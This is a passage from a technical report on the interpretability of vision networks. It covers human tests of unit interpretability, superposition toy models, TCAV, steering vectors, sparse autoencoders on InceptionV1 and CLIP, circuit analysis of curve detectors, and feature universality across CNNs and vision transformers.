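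With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network did better than InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt and the ViT did worse. Most differences between networks weren't statistically significant, and the team considered none of them large enough to matter in practice. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped overall. In the two CLIP models, later layers were clearly easier to understand than early ones.

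The high scores depended on an easy test. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, using photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with generated images as examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about how it responds to other images.

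The team didn't show generated images for ViTs because it regards the large-scale noise in Ghiasi and colleagues' method as little more than a random search for images that excite a unit. Reducing or removing the noise made the pictures unreadable again. This weakens the case that feature visualization worked on ViTs once repaired, at least for the 2022 version of the method.

### A flaw in the test

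The gap between CNNs and ViTs may be partly an artifact of the task. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 but replaced the strongly exciting examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range. These reveal little about what the unit detects, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for the ResNet and 53.6% for the ViT, apparently by using the weakly exciting photographs to rule out one of the answers.

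In the original study, the ResNet scored 83% and the ViT 80%. The ViT's score is about 27 points above its new baseline and the ResNet's is 23 above its own, so the order reverses. This shows that the ResNet's three-point lead is too small to rely on. It doesn't show that ViT units are easier to understand, because subtracting the baselines is a crude correction and the control covered only two of the nine networks.

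### From nine networks to 835

Zimmermann and colleagues automated the same task by replacing the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph q, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly exciting examples minus its average similarity to the weakly exciting ones. If this difference is Δ(q⁺) for the photograph that really excites the unit and Δ(q⁻) for the other, the probability of a correct answer is

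p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α sets how confident the answers are. With differences of 0.30 and −0.05, the bracket is 0.35, which gives a probability above one half. The unit's score is the average over 20 such tasks.

The automated scores correlated with the human scores at 0.98 when averaged by network and at 0.80 for single units. Noise in the human answers limited the single-unit correlation to about 0.82 at best. The team then used the scores to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

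The program scored more than 70 million units from 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. The best units scored about the same in every network, so most of the differences between networks came from the worst units. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Because the program does the same task as the human participants, these rankings may also have the flaw that Colin and colleagues found.

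### Architecture, scale and training

Attention does not appear to be the main obstacle to understanding units, since ViTs do not stand apart from CNNs. ConvNeXt has no attention and also scored below InceptionV1. In the 835 networks, linear layers, the only kind tested in ViTs, scored slightly higher than convolutional layers.

Training has clearer effects. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. Network dissection had also found large differences between AlexNets trained on different tasks. One trained to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors.

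Colin and colleagues compared six ViTs using features from sparse networks rather than raw units. Participants studied examples of a feature and then clicked where they expected it to fire in a new image. A score of 50 is chance level.

| Vision transformer | Training | Localizability score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 |
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 |
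| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 |

All the models except ViT-S are about the same size, so the 15-point gap between ViT-B and DINOv2 is probably due mostly to training. Models whose features fired in small, confined regions scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though six models are too few to say much about the cause. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though those features scored lowest in the clicking task.

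The effect of scale is harder to assess. Larger networks weren't easier to understand in the nine-network study, but wider layers tended to score higher in the larger study. Network dissection ranked ResNets above InceptionV1, the opposite of the later result. But network dissection counted the distinct concepts in a layer, and tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer raised that count. A network can therefore cover more concepts without its typical unit becoming clearer.

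### Verdict

Researchers still want to name the parts of a ViT, as network dissection did for CNNs, but they now get the names from CLIP or language models instead of using its method. Its pixel masks and fixed vocabulary were already a problem on CNNs, so transformers were only part of the reason for the change.

CLIP-Dissect runs on ViTs without modification, but none of these studies shows that its labels are as accurate on ViTs as on CNNs, so it can't yet be classed as *carried over unchanged*. The units themselves seem to have remained fairly interpretable, since people can predict what most strongly activates a ViT's MLP units about as well as they can for a ResNet's channels.

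## Finding features when one unit responds to several things

Naming a unit is only useful if it responds to one kind of thing, but many respond to several. Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) ruled out the possibility that it detects some subtle property all three share, because images generated to activate the unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies separately.

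Researchers call a unit that responds to several things polysemantic. Such units are hard to label, and they make it even harder to trace how units work together. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

One of the same network's middle layers has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such unit and instead spreads the information about cars over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network does this to save units, since it already had a clean car unit and mixed it with other features anyway. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. This is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving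 them overlapping directions, which are weighted combinations of units.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do learn to do this. They trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list, with a ReLU at the end. For three equally important features that are rarely active, the best arrangement in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle:

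d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores features by adding up their directions. To read one back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applies the ReLU. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own value, an effect called interference.

| Active features | Stored vector | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU | Squared error |
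|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference completely. When two are active, each of their readings is half what it should be, and when all three are active, every reading is zero. Whether the triangle is better than dropping a feature therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the triangle's average error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third. If each is active 90% of the time, the triangle's average error is 2.3, compared with 0.9 for dropping a feature.

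Neither coordinate of the stored vector has a single meaning. The second is 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3, so someone who inspected it alone would find a polysemantic unit. The vector still encodes all three features, but two of them lie along directions that don't match any unit.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it's very unclear how much of this generalizes to real networks. If it does, a ViT's residual stream, whose coordinates already have no special status, may also hold more features than its 768 dimensions. Either problem is a reason to look for directions instead of units.

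### Directions for concepts that people choose

Vision researchers had a method for this well before the toy models. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a class such as "zebra":

1. Collect photographs that show the concept, and some random photographs for comparison.
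2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations h at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The unit-length vector v perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph x of the class, calculate how the class score F_c would change if the activations moved a tiny step along v. This is the sensitivity S(x) = (∂F_c/∂h) · v.
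5. Report the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive.

For example, if the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8.

Step 4 separates TCAV from a linear probe, which ends once the classifier is trained. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that finding information in a layer doesn't explain how the model uses it. TCAV at least checks whether the class score is sensitive to that information.

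Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces some vector. The team therefore repeats the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keeps a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of InceptionV1, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. "Striped" remained the most important concept wherever the vectors passed. The team also found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" for aprons, a bias nobody had deliberately introduced.

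To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs with written-in captions, some of which were wrong. They used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture, and TCAV's scores closely matched this measure. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

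TCAV has some weaknesses. It counts only the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph gets a perfect score. The vector can also pick up things that often appear with the concept. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. TCAV also requires the user to think of the concept first.

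TCAV doesn't require convolution or meaningful units. Rotating a ViT's residual stream would rotate the gradient and the concept vector together and leave S unchanged, so TCAV suits transformers better than network dissection does. But it depends on gradients, so it inherits their problems in transformers. Applying it to the final patch tokens of a standard ViT would give a sensitivity of exactly zero, for the same reason that Grad-CAM fails there.

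### Probes and steering vectors in language models

Language researchers later used similar directions to change what a model does. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best head reached 83.3% on held-out examples. While the model generated text, they shifted the outputs of the most accurate heads by

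ασθ

where θ is the truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, truthfulness on a benchmark of common misconceptions rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Pushing harder made the answers less helpful.

Other methods don't use a classifier. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, then added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. Contrastive activation addition, a popular successor, averages such differences over many examples.

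Steering closely resembles TCAV mathematically. TCAV calculates what a small step along a direction would do to the output, and steering takes a large step. The historical connection is looser. Kim and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on linear probes in support of their approach, Li and colleagues credit the same work for theirs, and Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas co-wrote both the Kim and Li papers. These links show a common source and some continuity of people, but they don't show that steering vectors came from TCAV. For the idea of altering activations, Li and colleagues point to earlier work on controlling generated text. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), another influential paper on such directions, credits cognitive neuroscience.

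### Sparse autoencoders

These methods find only directions that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone. Olshausen and Field proposed the underlying idea, sparse coding, in the 1990s as a strategy that the brain's visual cortex might use.

Let x be the activations for one token, or for one position in a CNN. The SAE computes a strength f_i for each feature, then rebuilds x from the features' directions d_i:

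f = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. In the triangle example, the three directions add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) equals d₁ but also 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both reconstructions are perfect, but their total strengths are 1 and 4, so the penalty selects the one with a single feature.

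The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strong a feature is. If d₁ is the only active feature and its true strength is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest features for each token.

No formula gives the right dictionary size or λ. People usually set the size as a multiple of the layer's width and try several values. If the dictionary is too small, it leaves features out or merges them. If it is too large, it may split one feature into many narrow ones, and some entries may become dead features, which never fire. Dead features can be counted by running a large dataset through the SAE. A dictionary with many of them is effectively smaller than its nominal size.

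An SAE's features can all be clear and still omit something the network needs. To measure what is missing, researchers replace x with the reconstruction x̂ while the network runs and see how much its accuracy drops. A simpler measure is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) reports 85% to 95% on two CLIP models, averaged over layers, though for transcoders, a related tool that imitates MLP layers, rather than for SAEs.

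### Back to InceptionV1

Anthropic researchers used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model in October 2023, according to the paper list on the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Cunningham and colleagues published similar results the same year. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI trained dictionaries with millions of features on their own large models.

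Soon afterwards, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the old CNN in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, training SAEs on five early layers. Gorton used dictionaries two to eight times as large as the layers and 5 billion sampled activations for each. Most positions in an image produce only small activations, so the training oversampled the large ones.

Curve detectors were probably the best-understood units in any neural network. Earlier researchers had catalogued them by orientation, but had found none for some orientations. Gorton tested the SAE's features on synthetic curves and found some that matched the known units and others that responded to several of the missing orientations. The network had been detecting those curves through combinations of units that no one had examined.

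The SAEs also separated polysemantic units into several features. One unit that the earlier researchers couldn't categorize contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes. Another, known as a double curve detector, responded to curves in two very different orientations. The first SAE split it into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton raised λ, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the third was a flaw in the SAE. The choice of λ can therefore matter a lot, since someone who had trained only the first SAE might have reported the double curve as a real feature.

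Gorton's evidence consists of examples, and Gorton doesn't claim to have tested the pattern systematically. But the examples are better than most, because the paper shows photographs from ten levels of activation for each feature, from weak to strong. This avoids the problem in the previous section, where people understood only a unit's strongest responses.

InceptionV1 divides each of its later layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save computing time, Gorton first trained an SAE on a single branch, expecting each feature to stay within one. A later SAE, trained on a whole layer, showed that many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights in the branch with 5 by 5 filters. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of features that span more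 than one layer. Superposition in this CNN was therefore more extensive than researchers could have known from studying individual units.

### Sparse features in CLIP

Several people had already tried SAEs on CLIP's image encoder, but Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) were the first to study systematically whether the features could control it, in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, where single coordinates are least likely to mean anything, at every layer of a ViT-B/32.

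An image patch token typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a text token in GPT-2. The counts were highest near the centre of the image. The class token's counts were closer to those for text in the early layers and rose around layers 6 and 7. Some of the difference between images and text may come from the SAEs' settings, because a larger λ would lower the counts. But a list of several hundred features is hardly a simple description of one patch, and the comparison suggests that language models were easier to interpret with SAEs.

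To test whether a feature could control CLIP's output, the team set it to a high value on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. The steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. A feature that spreads the probability evenly over n words scores about 1/n, so one that moves it all to a single word scores about 1. A threshold of 0.10 includes features that promote up to about ten words equally.

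| Measure, near the end of the network | Result |
|---|---|
| SAE features above the threshold | 1,322 of 12,000 (11%) |
| Features that moved all the probability to one word | about 100 |
| Vocabulary words reachable with a sample of SAE features | about 550 (11%) |
| Vocabulary words reachable with a sample of neurons | about 50 (1%) |

The SAE's tenfold advantage over neurons came mainly from having far more features to try, which let it reach more words. Joseph and colleagues found that roughly the same proportion of neurons and features was steerable. The score also doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related, so a feature that raised "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that raised two breeds of dog.

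Practical tests give better support. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes "tiger" across a photograph and the model labels the image a tiger. Suppressing the SAE features that respond to text made the model more resistant to these attacks than earlier defences had. Suppressing a feature for blond hair helped it classify gender more accurately in photographs of celebrities. These edits worked best in the middle layers.

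*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used SAE features to adjust CLIP's class token without labelled examples. Classification accuracy rose on all three datasets tested with ViT-L/14, but by less than with the smaller ViT-B/16. Each dataset needed its own SAE, with a dictionary ten times the layer's width and 128 active features.

Ding and colleagues list 2025 work by Zaigrajew, Stevens, Olson and their coauthors in the same line of research, which includes arranging features into hierarchies and intervening on them to test their effects. The blind ratings and the clicking task described in the previous section suggest that people can understand such features fairly well.

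### The case against sparse autoencoders

SAEs take a lot of compute, and a simple method may do as well. For example, the difference between two average activations is also a direction, and it takes almost no compute to find. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares the common methods for steering language models and concludes that SAE steering is harder to evaluate and "has not shown a clear advantage in comparable settings". This also weakens the CLIP result, because single neurons are a weak baseline.

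Simple vectors also have limits. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) examined contrastive activation addition on 36 datasets, after earlier studies had found that it worked well for some behaviours and could backfire for others. The method also needs examples of a behaviour that someone has already named. Nobody could have collected examples for the missing curve detectors without suspecting that they existed. SAEs therefore have a stronger case for discovery than for control, and a benchmark that supplies the concept in advance tests only control.

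The instability of the features is harder to answer. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn partly different dictionaries simply because they started from different random weights, and the double curve shows that the settings also matter. A feature that appears in only one run may reflect the SAE more than the network. A feature is more trustworthy if it recurs across runs and if editing it changes the output as expected. The edits to CLIP meet the second condition for a handful of features.

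SAEs also have a limit that better training wouldn't remove. Chatzoudis and colleagues object that an SAE describes one layer at a time, so it doesn't show how features in one layer produce those in the next. Ding and colleagues similarly argue that SAE features describe patterns of activation well but are a poor basis for testing whether a pathway holds for all inputs. Both teams therefore switched to transcoders.

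Superposition causes problems even after researchers have separated the features. In the triangle, a later unit that reads feature 1 along d₁ also has a weight of −0.5 on features 2 and 3, even if they are irrelevant to what the unit computes. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general, rather than its behaviour on one example.

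### Verdict

TCAV runs on a ViT without modification. It would count as *carried over unchanged* only if its scores were also as faithful there as on InceptionV1, which none of these studies tests.

Researchers no longer treat single units as a network's basic features. They still want parts that each mean one thing, but they now learn them as directions in activation space. This change would have come without transformers, because looking at single units missed much of what InceptionV1, a convolutional network, had learned.

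This report gives no separate verdict on SAEs because they came to vision from language models. They are the best available way to find features nobody has thought of, but each feature needs a causal test before anyone relies on it.

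## Reading circuits from the weights of InceptionV1

A clean list of features still leaves open how a network computes them. Between March 2020 and April 2021, a group based mostly at OpenAI worked on this question for InceptionV1 by reading its weights. They published nine short articles, known together as the Circuits thread, in Distill, an online journal of machine learning. The journal described the thread as early-stage exploratory research. It put InceptionV1 at around 10,000 units, which it considered few enough for a group to study one by one. (The earlier figure of roughly seven thousand presumably leaves out some internal channels.)

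In *Zoom In*, the opening article, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative:

1. Features are the basic parts of a network. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, and often it is simply one unit.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The team called this universality.

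The third claim matters most when architectures change. If it held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a periodic table of visual features and use it across networks. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

### Establishing what a unit responds to

The team's main example was a family of ten units in mixed3b, a fairly early layer. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and most strongly to curves in a particular orientation that differs from unit to unit. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose them for *Curve Detectors* because curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers agree networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, and only a few layers separate these units from the pixels.

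Feature visualization produced curves for these units even when the team rewarded the program for finding other kinds of image. The photographs that most strongly activated unit 379, which the team studied most closely, also contained curves. Photographs that activated it weakly had curves that were too flat or slightly rotated, and curves rotated by more than 45 degrees produced the strongest negative values before the ReLU.

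Many of the photographs that most activated unit 379 showed clocks, but the unit was responding to the curves in them. To check whether it was a clock detector, the team multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight to the unit, which shows what raised or lowered the unit's value.

Nick Cammarata then sorted over 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. Strong activations matched his labels well, but they are rare. The unit fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and he saw no curve in many of the images that activated it. The team therefore multiplied the size of each response by its frequency, so that one response of 100 counts as much as a hundred responses of 1. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's output.

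The other 45% is a bigger gap than the team acknowledges. It blames labelling mistakes and noise, and its attribution pictures did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But his labels were supposed to be an independent check on the unit, and they are less independent if the team can use the network's activations to override them.

Artificial drawings give cleaner evidence because the experimenter controls everything in them. Some simple drawn curves raised the units' responses to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. Changes of colour or brightness made little difference, and sharper angles excited the units less. When the team rotated photographs, one unit's response faded as the response of the next unit in the family grew. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could move a response by several standard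 deviations.

### Reading the grid of weights

The layer below, mixed3a, contains simpler curve detectors that, unlike those in mixed3b, also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The connection from one mixed3a detector to one mixed3b detector is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position.

InceptionV1 doesn't store this grid directly. A 1 by 1 convolution first reduces the channels to a small number, and a 5 by 5 convolution then combines them. If V(k,b) is the weight from early unit b to intermediate channel k, and U_δ(a,k) is the weight from k to later unit a at offset δ, the combined weight is

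W_δ(a,b) = Σ_k U_δ(a,k) V(k,b)

This leaves out a ReLU between the two steps, so the grid is an approximation.

When the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. This happens because a long arc consists of short arcs laid end to end, each following the tangent at its own point. A short curve on the path of the long one is therefore evidence for it, while one off the path suggests some other shape.

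A smaller toy grid shows how this works. Suppose a later unit detects an arch, and these are its weights from an early unit that detects small arches:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Centre | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A large arch makes the early unit fire at the three positions with a weight of 2, for a total of 6. A texture of small arches, like fish scales, makes it fire at every position, and the negative weights cut the total to 3. If the later unit has a bias of −4, it outputs 2 for the large arch and 0 for the texture.

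Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the total. This probably helps remove the early detectors' weak responses to opposite curves. In the real grids, an early detector turned slightly away from the later one also often has larger weights at the end of the arc where its own orientation fits better.

Line detectors in mixed3a also contribute, along with many small weights that the team couldn't explain. The weights leading out of the curve detectors offer another check, since they connect to units in the next layer for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Detecting curves should help with finding all three.

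### Writing the weights by hand

If the explanation is right, someone who knows it should be able to build a curve detector without training one. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) did this with a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. The program started with edge filters, combined them into lines and early curves, and combined those into full curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but most of them repeat one pattern at different rotations, so writing the program required far fewer separate decisions.

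The handmade units approximated the natural units' responses to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but did not reproduce their tolerance for different colours and textures. The experiment shows that the mechanism the team described is enough to detect curves. It can't rule out that InceptionV1 also uses other mechanisms, because the small unexplained weights might matter on photographs even if they make little difference on clean drawings.

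The team could also test a circuit by editing it. *Zoom In* describes a circuit that spans four layers, with separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, then feed units that respond to a head facing either way. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right, which is the kind of specific error to expect if the description is right.

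### Other findings from the thread

Curve detectors are easy to guess in advance, so success with them might not extend to stranger features. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a that nobody had expected. They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. The team factorized the weights leading into these units, which summarizes a large table of numbers with a few patterns that account for most of it. They found two groups of lower units, one for fine detail and one for smooth texture, which each detector places on opposite sides. Eight of the 20 units in the next layer most strongly connected to these detectors help to find boundaries.

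These detectors and the curve detectors each come in rotated copies of one design, as do many other early units. Later layers have more mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) showed that the weights rotate or flip along with the features, so someone who understands one curve detector largely understands all ten.

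They also trained a loosely similar network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. It learned its own families of curve, boundary and fur detectors, as expected if these features naturally belong in such families. Its classification accuracy was very poor, though, because the team didn't try to tune it.

Two of the last articles looked at whole layers. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a layer splits into parallel branches, related units gather in the same branch. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related features sit in one of the four branches, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* found further examples in layers mixed4a to mixed4e, with similar features tending to appear in branches with the same filter size from layer to layer. These findings fit somewhat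 awkwardly with the previous section, which described sparse features that spread across branches. Both can be true if branches have specialities that aren't entirely confined to them.

*Weight Banding* describes horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer. They form in networks that average each channel over all positions before classifying, and they seem to preserve some layout information that the averaging would otherwise destroy. A ViT's MLP layers can't develop these stripes because their weights have no spatial dimension.

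### How much the group explained

In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units "quite well", including about 80% of those in early layers. The first five layers have 1,056 units, so the estimate implies that the group understood about 850 of them and roughly a quarter of the units in later layers. The group had studied some units for months and others for a few minutes. It had not necessarily traced the circuits of the units it understood, and Olah said that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

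By the time of *Zoom In*, the group had spent thousands of hours studying individual units. It expected the curve family to take a week, but the work took months, and *Curve Detectors* concludes that a complete account of ten units would fill a book. The team argues in its defence that the basics of a family are usually clear at a glance. That is fair for naming units, but the most convincing parts of the curve work, analysing the weights and building a copy by hand, were also slow.

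*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) automates some of the tracing by removing the weight grids that matter least to a chosen feature and drawing a diagram of the rest. A person still has to work out what the remaining connections do.

A common criticism is that the published examples were chosen because they were neat. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they picked colour and curve detectors with simple circuits to make the pattern easier to see, and that other units have more complicated weights. Readers of the overview of early layers could look beyond the chosen examples by clicking on any unit to inspect its strongest connections, but few would have had time to interpret them.

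The criticism that the group hand-picked its examples is weaker for single units than one might expect, because participants in Borowski and colleagues' study did not do significantly better on the group's chosen channels than on random ones. No comparable test exists here for circuits. Most of the detailed examples come from early layers, which have fewer units and less to trace. Polysemantic units make the later layers harder to follow.

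Even the best example, the work on curve detectors, was incomplete. The original team thought that "double curve" units helped to fill the gaps between its ten curve detectors, but Gorton later found the missing curve detectors, which the team had overlooked despite months of work on individual units. The team's account of the units it did cover was not wrong.

### Universality among CNNs

*Zoom In* sets a demanding standard for universality. Researchers should first show that the same features form in many networks, and not just correlated ones, such as a fur detector in one network and a dog detector in another that often fire on the same photographs. They should then find matching features in several layers of each network and show that the weights connecting those features are similar across networks.

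The evidence in *Zoom In* fell well short of this, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. Some features also appeared in networks trained to recognize places instead of objects.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* found the same detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. The team factorized the incoming weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet, and again found one pattern for fine detail and one for smooth texture, with nearly opposite spatial arrangements. InceptionV1 has a narrow intermediate step that might have made the two patterns unusually clean, but they also appeared in networks without one.

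This is evidence for a shared circuit, but only for one family of detectors, all in CNNs. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called the recurrence of circuits the most remarkable part, because each network is "literally learning the same weights, connecting the same neurons together".

### Universality between CNNs and ViTs

A ViT lacks a CNN's local filters, so it can't learn the same weights. The claim about circuits therefore has to be that both networks implement the same algorithm using different operations. The claim about features can stay as it is, and researchers have tested it in three main ways.

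Raghu and colleagues compared whole layers of ViTs and ResNets. They ran the same images through both networks and recorded how similar a layer's activations were for every pair of images. This gives one table of similarities per layer. With K and L as the centred tables for two layers, the comparison is

CKA(K,L) = ⟨K,L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K,L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator removes differences of scale. A score of 1 means the two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. The lower half of the ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT, and the ResNet's upper half matched about the next third. The ViT's last layers did not resemble any part of the ResNet very closely.

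The two architectures therefore share a good deal of information, especially in their early layers, but the score doesn't measure whether they share features. Rotating a layer's activations leaves every similarity in the table unchanged, so a layer with ten clean curve detectors would get the same scores as a layer that mixes the same information across all its coordinates.

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) instead compares individual units across eight models trained in different ways: three image generators, three ResNets and two ViTs. The team passed generated images through the ResNets and ViTs, resized every unit's activation map to a common grid, and correlated pairs of units over all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's best matches. Some units had counterparts across generators, ResNets and ViTs.

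This is the most direct evidence that features recur in ViTs, because it examines actual units and where in the image they fire. But because the method looks for matches, it shows that some features are shared, not that most are. It also relies on correlation, which *Zoom In* warned might confuse a fur detector with a dog detector. The seven kinds of evidence the Distill team assembled for curve detectors would distinguish such cases, but nobody could apply them by hand to every match.

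If networks store features as directions, units may be the wrong things to match between models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains one dictionary for several models. An encoder turns one model's activations into a short list of active features, and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activations from the same list. A feature that exists in only one model is of little use for rebuilding the others. The team found shared features ranging from colours and textures to parts of objects.

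That study used DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on labels. All three are vision transformers, so the result supports universality across kinds of training but doesn't test whether it holds between CNNs and ViTs. The method is also designed to push the dictionary towards shared features, so finding a shared dictionary is weaker evidence than how well one model's features reconstruct another's activations.

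None of the three studies compares how features are built. To compare how curves are built, researchers would have to find short and long curve detectors in a ViT and trace the connection between them. A curve with a radius of 60 pixels usually crosses several 16-pixel patches, so attention would have to combine the pieces. Walmer and colleagues found heads that attend a fixed step up, down or sideways, and these could help combine them. It is still unknown whether trained ViTs use these heads to join short curves along the tangent, as InceptionV1 does with its 5 by 5 grids.

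## Adapting circuit analysis to transformer language models

The team that read curve detectors from InceptionV1's weights worked with units that had clear meanings and fixed grids of weights between neighbouring layers. A transformer language model has no such grids, and its units turned out to be much harder to read. Olah worked on this problem with colleagues at Anthropic, and in December 2021, eight months after the last article of the Circuits thread, Elhage and colleagues published the framework used in earlier sections. They kept the Circuits project's aims but changed the method for reading weights.

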